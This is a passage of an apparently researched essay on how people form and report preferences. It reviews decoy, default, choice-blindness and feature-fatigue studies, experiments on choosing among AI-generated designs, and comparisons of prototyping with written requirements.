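Hsee and Zhang argue that differences of amount, such as chocolate size, matter a lot to people comparing options but hardly at all to people experiencing just one, whereas differences of kind, such as a good or bad memory, matter in both situations. In another of their studies, students imagined selling copies of their own poetry book. Those who compared several sales figures predicted happiness of 3.34 out of 9 for 80 copies and 8.54 for 240. Those who saw only one figure predicted 7.14 for 80 copies and 7.86 for 240.

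The evidence for this theory is weaker than for the reversals themselves. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the studies with 824 people. The poetry result replicated, but a study in which people actually performed a task with pleasant or unpleasant words did not. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the chocolate experiment remains unreplicated. For the clinic, the theory suggests that patients who compare apps will overrate the difference between two taps and five, but judge more accurately whether they want reminders at all. This prediction is worth checking, but the evidence is too weak for the manager to rely on it.

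### An option that nobody wants

Adding a third option can change how people choose between the original two. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this *attraction effect* in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). When the added option, called a decoy, is clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other, a larger share of people choose the original that is clearly better than the decoy. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they offered another group a plainer pen as well, only 2% took the plainer pen, but 46% took the elegant one.

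The *compromise effect* is a pull towards options with middling attributes, which is different from a pull towards the middle position in a grid of designs. In the same paper, people split evenly between a camera at $170 and one at $240. When a third camera at $470 was added, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% the cheapest. Among those who chose one of the original two, the $240 model's share rose from 50% to 72%.

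Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that decoys produced the attraction effect when numbers described every attribute, but generally not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is inferior and to have no strong prior preference between the other options, and that many of the failed studies did not meet these conditions.

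The decoy effect can also occur with pictures. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found it in *Not Just for Consumers* (2013) when people judged which of three rectangles was largest. Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling showed in *When the Good Looks Bad* (2018) that a decoy can also make the similar, better option less popular, depending on the design and layout of the shapes. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that a third option can also change the difference between joint and separate evaluation.

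A decoy is therefore a bigger concern when a team presents prototypes as a table of prices and specifications than when people try them. Even in a table, it can only sway people who were close to undecided. The elegant pen's share rose by ten points, so many people would have made the same choice with or without the decoy.

### Settings people keep and choices they forget

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. When there was no default and everyone had to answer, 79% agreed. This last result suggests that the opt-in default hid a preference that most people would express if asked.

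Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, if half of a clinic's patients would turn on app reminders themselves, about 77% would have them if reminders were on by default. The effect varied widely between studies and was larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. Publication bias may have inflated the average. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, found that the average effect of all kinds of nudges nearly vanished once they corrected for this bias, but the evidence was inconclusive for structural changes, the group that includes defaults.

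Every generated prototype comes with defaults that the user didn't request, and continued use is weak evidence that the user wants them. If patients keep using an app that shares their appointments with a family member unless they opt out, the clinic can't infer that they want to share them.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, participants then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. On three of these trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps immediately, and 26% by a generous count. Many gave reasons for preferring the face they had actually rejected, sometimes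 citing a feature that only that face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

People also often fail to notice when a product they chose is swapped for another. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall and colleagues had 180 shoppers taste jams and smell teas, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed it at least half the time. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who rate AI output.

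When people don't notice that the option they chose was swapped for another, it weakens the case for a common practice in prototype testing, asking people why they picked a version and treating their explanation as the requirement behind the choice. It doesn't prove that they had no preference, because they may have forgotten a choice that mattered little or trusted the experimenter.

### Feature fatigue

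A few experiments let people use a product after choosing it. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) reports three studies with digital audio and video players. In the first, students compared three models with different numbers of features. They expected the model with the most features to be the hardest to use, but more than 60% chose it. In the second, students designed their own player from a list of 25 features and included about 20 on average.

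The third study, recounted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, compared people's judgements of two players, one with seven features and one with 21, before and after use. About two thirds preferred the 21-feature player before use, but fewer than half did after working with the players in the laboratory. Users of the simpler player were also more satisfied.

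Thompson and colleagues explain the change by proposing that people care more about what a product can do before they use it, and more about how easy it is to use afterwards. The students had already predicted that the complex model would be harder to use but gave this too little weight, so better information about usability might not have changed their choice.

For example, suppose that x features give a player capabilities worth 8√x to its owner but reduce its value by x because they make it harder to use. The value in use is then 8√x − x, which is highest at 16 features. If people counted only two thirds of the difficulty before buying, the player would look best to them at 36 features, where its value in use is 12 instead of 16. In Thompson and colleagues' model, the number of features that maximizes initial choice is also too high, and the best number for the company falls as it puts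 more weight on future sales.

The students went wrong when they chose from descriptions, which is also how people judge a written list of requirements, and hands-on use corrected part of the error. Thompson and colleagues' advice to companies includes market research "in which consumers use actual products or prototypes", according to an article summary quoted in Experientia's *Defeating feature fatigue*. In a report by the Smith School of Business (2006), Rust similarly advised shoppers to try a product and compare several before buying.

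What people do with the prototype matters, though. A patient who flicks through twenty apps in a waiting room is looking at what each one offers, while a patient who has to reschedule an appointment with each app is much more like the students who had used the players.

### Preferences waiting for the right product

Itamar Simonson, whose own experiments helped establish the attraction and compromise effects, argued in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea of constructed preference too far. *The Synthesis of Preference* summarizes his argument that researchers often chose less realistic methods that made such effects likely, and neglected *inherent preferences*, which do not depend on the context of the choice. These preferences can be dormant, so people may be disposed to like a combination of features that no one has built yet, and discover this only when they encounter it. Simonson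 expected inherent preferences to have the most influence when people experience an object and have few reference points.

On this account, a prototype can reveal a preference that no interview would have found. A patient can't ask for an app that offers cancelled slots to the next person in the queue if she has never heard of one. If she has spent years waiting for appointments and likes the app as soon as she sees it, she probably wanted to be seen sooner before the demonstration.

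*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that the term "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. It adds that context can shape both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they actually enjoy it. The two accounts are therefore harder to tell apart, since a patient who still likes the app after three months might have learned to like it.

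The clinic could still run an experiment that randomly varies how patients first see the cancelled-slot feature, showing it early or late, next to a weak or a strong alternative, and switched on or off. All patients would then use the same app for several months. The groups' preferences should continue to differ if the first presentation created them, and should converge if it only disturbed existing ones.

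Even if patients' reactions converged, months with the same app could have given them all the same acquired taste. It would be more convincing if facts recorded beforehand, such as how long each patient had waited for past appointments, predicted who ended up liking the feature. Simonson and Aner Sela looked for genetic influences on preferences by comparing identical and fraternal twins in *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* (2011). They found signs that liking for jazz, mustard and even hybrid cars is heritable, though hybrid cars are too new for anyone to have inherited a taste for them specifically. But the tendency to choose a compromise option also appeared to be heritable, so being susceptible to context can itself be a stable disposition.

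Some evidence suggests that constructed preferences fade. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, measured how much people valued various features of a job before, during and after a choice between job offers. While people were deciding, their ratings shifted to favour the offer they were leaning towards, and the shift later subsided. This supports both sides to some extent, because choosing changed what people said they valued, but they also had earlier preferences to return to.

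Whether the evidence favors construction depends on the attribute. It does for numbers on an unfamiliar scale, trade-offs between unlike things such as money and probability, and settings that people have never thought about. Reactions to even an abstract attribute can be stable if people know it well. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales of the poetry book with a professor's grade, students gave almost identical ratings whether they saw one grade or several.

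Simonson's account is more plausible for attributes that people feel directly during use, such as comfort, physical effort or a confusing menu. Stocking "soft" and "firm" pillows may affect whether a shopper picks the "medium" one, but it has little effect on whether their neck hurts in the morning. The failure of decoys in tasting experiments fits this view, as does the change of mind among people who had used the complicated players. The jam swaps are a reason for caution because they show that people can be vague about a taste they reported moments earlier.

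### Months of use

None of these experiments followed people as they used a product over a long period. The students in the feature-fatigue studies used the players for a single session, which is long enough to find a menu annoying but too short to learn it, so we can't tell how their preferences would have changed with longer use. After six months, their preference for the simpler player might have weakened because they had mastered the 21 features or stopped noticing the ones they never used. It might also have grown if they had to get past the same unnecessary menu every day.

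Brief studies also miss features that people need rarely. A patient may have to send a scan to another hospital only once every two years, but on that day may care about little else in the app. A laboratory session also cannot show who would have given up on the product.

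## Experiments on choosing among generated designs

In the laboratory experiments, researchers selected each bet, camera and jam individually. A generator produces dozens of options, some unlike anything people have seen, and the person choosing may also have written the prompt. Only a few studies have examined such choices directly, and most are small. The largest compared people's picks with a separate measure of which design was best.

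### Judging drones by their looks

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students at an American university to pick the best drone for a written brief. Of these, 29 were drone hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. An AI system had generated the drones, and a physics simulator had estimated how each would fly. One brief came from a fire department that wanted to monitor wildfires. The drone had to hover for a long time, rise quickly, stay steady in a cross-wind and carry at least 10 kg of equipment.

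Each student worked on three briefs, with 2, 8 and 16 drones to choose from. They chose three times for each brief, once with 3D pictures, once with performance figures and once with both. The table gives the share of students who picked the best drone.

| Drones to choose from | Pictures only | Figures only | Both | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 97% | 64% | 50% |
| 8 | 1% | 48% | 30% | 12.5% |
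| 16 | under 1% | 41% | 24% | 6% |

Students chose best when they saw only the numbers. Adding pictures made them less accurate in all six comparisons (two groups of students and three briefs), and the drop was statistically significant in all but the hobbyists' choice among 16 drones.

In the most striking case, people chose between two drones. The better one hovered for 429 seconds, lifted 50 kg and cost $657, while the other hovered for 212 seconds, lifted 27 kg and cost $845. Of the 155 people who chose the better drone from the numbers alone, 55 switched to the worse one when they could also see both drones.

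With pictures alone, students did far worse than if they had picked at random. The best drone in every set had at least one propeller above or below the level of its body, and the best in the set of eight was also lopsided. Students preferred symmetrical drones with everything on one level. When shown pictures of the set of eight, 41% chose a conventional four-propeller drone, which was the most expensive in the set and lifted less than half as much as the best. Only 1% chose it from the numbers.

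These results therefore apply when the best option looks odd. If the best drones had looked conventional, the same taste would have made students more accurate, and pictures might have seemed helpful. Three sets of drones are too few to show how often a generator's best designs look odd.

Xu and colleagues also suggest, on weak evidence, that having many options overwhelms people. Accuracy fell as the sets grew, but a correct guess is also less likely among sixteen drones than among two, and each set size went with a different brief. Students who saw only the figures did about four times as well as chance with eight drones and more than six times as well with sixteen.

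### What made a drone the best

"Best" depended on a formula. Xu and colleagues used a standard engineering method called TOPSIS, which compares each drone with two imaginary ones. The ideal drone has the best value in the set on every measure, and the worst drone has the worst value on every measure. If a drone's distance from the ideal is d⁺ and its distance from the worst is d⁻, then

score = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻),

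and the drone with the highest score wins. The four measures were hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost, all with equal weight. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so the formula in effect counted lifting power twice. It also used the same weights for every brief, although the briefs had different priorities.

The weights don't matter for the pair of drones, because one is better on all four measures. They matter more for the set of sixteen. The official winner could lift 241 kg, hovered for 238 seconds and cost $1,584. A conventional rival could lift 154 kg, hovered for 194 seconds and cost $806. Adding pictures raised the rival's share of the choices from 9% to 36%. For a customer who needs to carry 10 kg of cameras, the rival could easily be the better purchase.

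Xu and colleagues also changed their formula after collecting their data, switching to TOPSIS. Responses had differed sharply between the sets of eight and sixteen under their earlier method, but this irregularity disappeared with TOPSIS.

Distrust of odd shapes may also have been sensible. The instructions warned students that the designs might not work in real life and asked them to consider factors that the simulator had missed. One student thought that asymmetrical drones would be harder to maintain because they need specialised parts, and another that symmetrical ones would be easier to manufacture. A third wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Nobody built the drones, so we don't know how many of these doubts were correct.

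Other doubts are harder to defend. One student ruled out three asymmetrical drones, believing that symmetry strongly affects hover time, but the simulator had already estimated hover time for each drone. A reaction to appearance is most useful when it picks up something the figures leave out. If the clinic had already measured how much each booking app reduces missed appointments, a patient's hunch about this would add little, but the patient might still notice that the text is too small to read.

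### A pull towards the middle

The drone students avoided designs that looked unusual to them. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) tested whether people's preference for a design depends on the other designs shown with it. For each of eight themes, they arranged posters on a scale from −3 (sparsest) to +3 (busiest). A varied set covered the whole scale, with two posters at the centre, while a similar set contained only posters from −1 to +1. Fifty people saw the eight posters of each set in a randomly ordered grid and chose the one they liked most.

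The two central posters received 56% of the choices in varied sets and 34% in similar sets, compared with 25% for random picking. People gave similar reasons for choosing central posters and other posters. "More attractive" was the reason for 46% of central choices and 43% of the others, and "more creative" for 29% and 33%.

Chen and Jiao attribute the result to *ensemble perception*, the visual system's ability to quickly average things seen together. They think this average acts as an anchor, so posters close to it seem more appealing. They acknowledge that the compromise effect, which drew camera buyers to the middle model, would produce the same pattern.

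A simpler explanation is that some people may just like moderately busy posters. They would pick a central poster from a varied set, but in a similar set every poster is moderately busy, so they would have little reason to favour the central ones. Asking people to rate posters one at a time would have revealed this preference, but the experiment did not do so.

Chen and Jiao's counting method also complicates the comparison. Each similar set had four posters at the central position, but they counted only two of them as central. If the other two were just as popular, central posters took about 68% of the choices in similar sets, compared with 50% expected by chance. The preference for the centre still looks stronger in varied sets, where central posters took 56% of the choices, compared with 25% expected by chance, but an ordinary taste for moderate posters would also produce that difference.

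Shifting the range would be a better test. If people saw posters from 0 to +6 and their favourites moved up to +3, the middle of the new range, the display would be shaping their preference. If their favourites stayed near 0, people would be following their own taste.

Chen and Jiao made their posters by hand to control how much the designs varied, but the answer also matters for generated designs. If people choose the middle of the range, whoever sets the range can change which design wins. A supplier who wanted a crowded booking app to win could add several even more crowded ones to the tablet. Unlike the agenda setter in the formal model, the supplier would not have to leave out the app that patients would otherwise prefer.

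### Stopping after two or three rounds

Most generators let people ask for changes, so users also have to decide when to stop. *EasyFashion* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns a reference picture and some text into a garment, displays it on a model of the user's body and produces sewing patterns. Thirty people, most with no experience of making clothes, designed something they wanted and stopped when it reasonably matched what they had in mind.

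Participants typically stopped after two or three rounds and rarely went beyond five. They rated their overall satisfaction with the system at 1.73 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). They stopped most often because the garment was already close enough. The second most common reason was that they were less motivated to continue because they were taking part in a study and not buying anything.

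Qu and colleagues note that such quick agreement could mean either efficient progress or premature stopping. We can't tell which from the ratings, because people were judging a picture of the garment. One participant had a tailor make her dress from the system's patterns after a single round of design. It fitted well and was the right length, but the fabric she had chosen was too stiff for the style. She didn't regret the choice, but the preview hadn't shown the problem.

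Stopping early gives the first output a lot of influence. Qu and colleagues saw signs that people generated something first and decided what they wanted after looking at it. Someone who works this way and makes only two rounds of changes will probably finish close to the first output. That is fine if the first output was nearly right, but someone with unusual taste might need ten rounds to get away from it.

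Even a small effort can stop people from asking for things they want. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (Bhat, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 14 people redesigned a health-tracking app with Figma Make, an AI tool that builds interfaces from written instructions. One participant had talked beforehand about badges, explanations of the measurements, a workout tracker and adaptive workout plans, but asked the tool only for the workout tracker. Another settled for a chart of steps and weather because a further prompt would take extra time. A team that relied only on the finished designs to learn what these people wanted would have missed several of their ideas.

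### Features nobody asked for

The model also added features that the participants had not requested. Bhat and colleagues found that people often kept or adapted these features, which made it difficult to say whose idea each one was.

The participants felt in charge. On a five-point scale, they gave an average rating of 4.29 to the statement that they were in control of the design and 2.50 to the statement that the AI had pushed them in certain directions. These ratings are weak evidence, since people in the choice-blindness experiments confidently explained choices they had never made. Better evidence is that most of the features participants requested can be traced to sticky notes a researcher had written while discussing their ideas with them before they used the tool.

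The model's defaults were more visible in some features than in others. Three participants asked for a chatbot, and their designs all used the familiar window with message bubbles, suggested questions and a text box. People who asked for charts got very different results, including a single health score, a weekly forecast and a graph combining several measurements. Two people who redesigned the menstrual cycle display also got quite different screens. The model may have had one strong convention for chatbots and several for charts, or people may have had clearer ideas about their own data than about how a chat window should look.

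Professional designers can defer to a model too. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 professionals with 2 to 24 years of experience to sketch a new AI tool for designers in 20 minutes. Each chose one value to build the concept around from a list of ten, including creativity, privacy and trust, and then used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT for help.

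In 13 of the 18 sessions, the researchers saw designers accept early suggestions partly because they sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. One designer later said the suggestions had created a false sense of having explored the possibilities thoroughly. Another, who was working on creativity, could no longer distinguish their own values from ChatGPT's. A third accepted the first coherent response, then deliberately questioned it and found problems they had missed.

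More designers chose efficiency than any other value. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as a sign that AI tools had already narrowed what designers imagine, but pressure at work explains it at least as well. The designers picked their value before they consulted the AI, and one attributed the choice to tight deadlines and poorly allocated resources at their studio.

The study had no comparison group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the early acceptance was due to the AI's apparent expertise. Having only 20 minutes may also have contributed, since designers have always tended to settle for the first adequate idea when time is short.

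Working with the AI also helped some designers understand their own aims. One began with "creativity" as the value, tried several times to explain it to ChatGPT and realised that they meant something narrower, the ability to make unexpected connections between distant ideas. The designer may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the exchange may have given them a new aim. A controlled experiment could separate the two by having everyone write down their aims, showing AI suggestions to a random half, and asking everyone to state their aims again some weeks later. Neither Bhat and colleagues nor Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues designed their studies to do this, so they give examples of people whose aims shifted or became clearer but don't measure how often suggestions cause these changes.

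### Copying from examples

*Design fixation* is the tendency to reuse features of an example without meaning to, and researchers studied it long before generative AI. It matters here because every generated option is also an example. A patient who has seen twenty booking apps with a calendar on the first screen may struggle to imagine an app without one there.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could. Everyone first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. A third then worked unaided, a third could search Google Images and a third could use the 2023 version of Midjourney, an AI image generator.

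In the study's statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the 14 features when people worked unaided, 4.6 when they could search for images and 4.9 when they could use Midjourney. Both kinds of help increased copying, but the difference between them was small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. People with Midjourney also produced somewhat fewer and less varied sketches than people working unaided, but these estimates were uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

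The interviews suggested that some people stopped copying the example and copied the AI's pictures instead. The score counted only features of the example, so it would not have measured copying from the AI's pictures.

Other experiments have had different results, and *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool, describes the findings on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. Copying also has benefits. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises research on design contests, which found that entrants who can see the leading entries produce work that is better on average, but less original, than the work of entrants who can't. A clinic that needs one good booking app might accept less originality in exchange for better quality.

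The loss of originality is easier to see when comparing many people's work. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people who used AI to write stories were individually more creative, but their stories became more alike. Each writer could reasonably prefer the AI-assisted version without knowing that others were getting something similar.

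### How much the generator decides

A generator's default tendencies influence its designs most when people give it little input. In *Focus Gen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) used one image generator for five kinds of design, including logos, packaging and interiors, and varied the source of the preferences that guided it. They measured how varied the images were with CLIP, a model that represents images as points, with similar images close together.

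| Source of the preferences | Average distance, all five tasks | Interiors |
|---|---|---|
| A generic AI assistant told to be imaginative | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Simulated people with invented life stories | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Real people answering an open question | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Real people's answers more than doubled the variety on average and made interiors five times as varied. The generator could evidently produce many kinds of room, but with the generic assistant it kept producing similar ones, often in a modern minimalist style. An instruction to "think outside the box" did not prevent this. Greater variety does not mean better design, since random pictures would also score highly on this measure.

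The form of the question also affected the result. When Choi and colleagues asked people a fixed list of questions, such as which lighting and furniture they wanted, variety fell from 0.26 to 0.20. The people who write a questionnaire can therefore also narrow a set of designs through the questions they ask.

The software around the generator also affects how widely people explore designs. *IdeaBlocks* (2025) describes an interface that lets people express and reuse several visual directions. Participants using it generated an average of 123 images in 20 minutes, compared with 58 using a more basic interface. Whoever chooses the interface can therefore change the set of designs users choose from, even when the model stays the same.

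A wider set can give people new ideas. Choi and colleagues asked 16 creative professionals to use the simulated people as a virtual focus group. One was designing a coffee festival poster and saw a version built around a caffeine molecule, which she had not considered. When asked whether the system had suggested ideas they hadn't thought of, the professionals gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 7. Choi and colleagues warn that this question made the desired answer obvious, and give more weight to the specific ideas that people adopted.

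In Bhat and colleagues' study, generated designs sometimes helped participants recognize what they wanted. One participant who called their prompt "not very coherent" still found that the generated screen captured what they meant, and said that at times they could not have put it into words. This fits Simonson's idea of a dormant preference, though a vague wish may be easy to satisfy because many different screens would seem to match it.

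Reactions can also move a generator away from its default designs, especially if people can do more than vote. *GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for applications whose screens an AI creates on demand. The designer of such an application can inspect only a sample of the screens it will produce. With GUIDE, the designer corrects a sample screen, and the system uses the difference between the two versions to revise its instructions and the way it scores later screens. An edit carries more information than a vote because it can show what should change and introduce something that was in none of the options.

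Twelve practitioners used the tool and then rated screens without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred screens from the generators they had corrected to screens from a strong alternative, which relied on example screens and a style guide written by a model. Because the raters had made the corrections themselves, the generators had moved closer to their designers' intentions. No end users took part in the study.

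## Prototypes compared with written requirements

Reactions to a prototype depend on the display, how familiar the design looks and which version people see first. A team that ignores reactions for these reasons has to rely on what people can describe in advance, which may be no better. Software engineers began comparing the two approaches in the early 1980s, when even a rough prototype took weeks to build.

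### Seven student teams

In 1982, seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles spent ten weeks building the same product, an interactive program that estimates the cost of a software project. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) reports the experiment. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and a design specification first. The other three wrote neither, but had to have a working prototype by the halfway point. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) lists the averages for each group, with quality scored from 0 to 10.

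| | Three prototyping teams | Four specifying teams |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Hours of work per team | 325 | 584 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

The prototyping teams did about 45% less work. Their programs were smaller and easier to use, but offered less functionality and weaker protection against crashes and lost data. The four scores add up to 18.2 for both groups, so the better method depends on which qualities the customer cares about most.

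*Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of such comparisons, describes one likely reason for the difference in size. When someone proposed a new feature, a specifying team would happily agree because it was only another sentence in the document, while a prototyping team would add it if there was time. Like the specifying teams, students who designed their own audio players from a list were quick to add features.

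With only seven teams, the results could be partly luck. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so even if all three prototyping teams had beaten the other four on ease of use, chance alone would produce that result one time in 35. The groups also differed from the start. Members of the prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 in the specifying teams, and 18 months in Pascal, compared with 7. The prototyping teams were also smaller, so their 45% saving in total hours was a saving of only about a third per member.

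Another weakness of the ratings is that Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt scored the programs themselves. Kwan and Berry describe the raters as the course leaders, who had also commented on the specifications and prototypes, so a team that followed their comments might score well without pleasing anyone else. About 70% of the code was for the user interface, the part of a program that people can judge most easily from a prototype. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the method influences which qualities a team attends to, but it doesn't show which method serves users better.

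In *Specifying and Prototyping*, Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that starting with a document and starting with a prototype both work because each makes the team think carefully about the problem once before building the final product. If they are right, some of the benefit of prototyping would occur even if nobody reacted to the prototype. Their explanation fits the tied totals, but it doesn't explain why the two groups were good at different things.

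Mathiassen and colleagues later had two student teams in Denmark build the same program with a mixture of specifications and prototypes. The teams averaged 7.84 for robustness and 7.00 for ease of use, higher than either group in the original experiment. But they had better computers and fewer other courses, and two of their three raters were also their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues call the findings "not conclusive".

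### "I'll know it when I see it"

Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, criticised the rule that a team must complete its documents before building anything. The rule had led many teams to write elaborate specifications for screens that nobody yet understood, and then produce large amounts of unusable code. He preferred to start from an early working version when users say "I'll know it when I see it". Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, says that users typically give this answer when asked what screen layout they need in a new system.

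People can also give a definite answer that turns out to be wrong. In the early 1980s TRW, where Boehm worked, agreed to build an information system for more than a thousand users at a government organisation. The contract required it to respond in less than one second. After the requirements had reached 2,000 pages, the designers found that meeting that limit would take more than 25 large minicomputers and cost nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then tested a prototype and learned that a four-second response would satisfy users 90% of the time. A system with a four-second response would cost $30 million.

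Boehm's accounts differ on where the one-second figure came from. In 2000 he attributed it largely to surveys of users' needs, but in *Be Careful What You Wish For. You May Get It* (2004) he blames marketing enthusiasm and small demonstrations of existing products. Those products slowed to 2.5 seconds under the customer's full workload. If the later account is correct, demonstrations helped cause the mistake that a more realistic prototype corrected.

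Written requirements can also be incomplete, or describe something the reader can't picture. In *Up-Front Requirements*, Shore recalls a project that postponed access control and reporting because they seemed unimportant. After the first release, the team learned that nobody could use the software without them. A person who had signed the requirements, which included screenshots, later turned out to be expecting a web application instead of a Windows one. Shore thinks the customers took part in the meetings but couldn't picture the product from the materials.

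A precise requirement can be harmful even when everyone understands it. Boehm describes a specification for a text editor that required a button on the window for every operation. The buttons left too little space for the text, and the developer couldn't move any of them to menus because the specification had fixed the layout.

These stories show how written requirements fail, but not how often. Kwan and Berry summarise two broader studies by MacCormack and colleagues. In the first, of 29 products from 17 internet software companies, products that got market feedback earlier tended to receive better ratings from a panel of industry observers. In the second, of 29 projects from 2000 and 2001, early prototyping was associated with higher productivity and fewer customer-reported defects. More complete requirements were also associated with higher productivity, but not after the researchers accounted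 for other practices. Both studies relied on questionnaires, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to prototype early.

A person who has already used prototypes may be able to write much better requirements. Berry was the customer for a drawing program. Its developer had planned to spend two months on requirements, but he made her spend nearly five, during which she wrote eleven versions of a user's manual that served as the specification. Coding and testing then took 3.4 months instead of the planned six, and the project finished on time. Berry knew what he wanted partly because he had used prototypes made by earlier students.

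### Explaining a preference can change it

Asking people to think about why they like something, which a team might do to avoid hasty reactions, has made their choices worse in some experiments. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than those who did not.

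Wilson and Schooler also asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course, much as a team might fill in a requirements template. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria, and evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

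Disagreeing with experts isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since a person may just like a different jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and used a better test by measuring whether people were happy with their choice weeks later. They showed 43 female students five posters, one Monet, one Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including two of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then picked a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

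Of the students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, a different experimenter reached 40 of the students by phone and asked whether they still had their poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale that combined these answers and averaged about zero, the students who had analysed their reasons scored −0.26 and the others scored 0.26, a gap of about half a standard deviation of the individual answers.

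Wilson and colleagues argue that people can't always tell why they like something, so they name features that are easy to put into words. Someone who enjoys a Monet may find it easier to say that haystacks are boring than to explain the enjoyment. They then adopt the opinion that their reasons imply, but return to their original taste after living with the poster. In support of this, students in both groups liked their chosen poster equally well just before they took it. But the switch to humorous posters can't fully explain the lower satisfaction, because students who analysed their reasons and still chose an art poster were also less satisfied than those who chose one without analysing their reasons.

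All three experiments come from the same research group, and the jam and poster samples were small. Later work suggests the effect depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000) that giving reasons worsened people's judgements of advertisements but improved their estimates of facts. Knowledge may also matter. In an earlier study, Wilson and colleagues found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

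These findings complicate the idea of a considered goal, which is supposed to combine information, experience and reflection. In the poster study, people who reflected before living with a poster made choices that matched their later views less well than unexplained first reactions did. But a poster has no hidden functions, and people use it by looking at it. A booking app may look just as appealing and still lose appointments, which a first reaction to its appearance would not reveal.

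### Changing a prototype during the meeting

When a prototype took weeks to build, a customer's reaction might arrive too late to change much, but that delay has nearly disappeared for simple screens. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* reports interviews with eight product owners at XITASO, a German software company, between December 2025 and April 2026. Three of them use AI to make clickable prototypes that they can change while talking to a customer. They use the prototypes to check whether a workflow is feasible, whether all the necessary data is available and how to arrange the screen. The AI can also update the written requirements to match, so product owners can use a customer's reaction and still keep the document.

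Working quickly also lets mistakes into the document. One product owner found an AI-written requirement that wrongly made users register every time they logged in. Another had passed on a requirement without checking it, and the developer disliked its highly technical description. Developers may also receive the finished text without hearing the conversation that led to it. The study's author, who works at XITASO, interviewed only product owners who already used AI and didn't ask customers whether the live changes had given them a better product.

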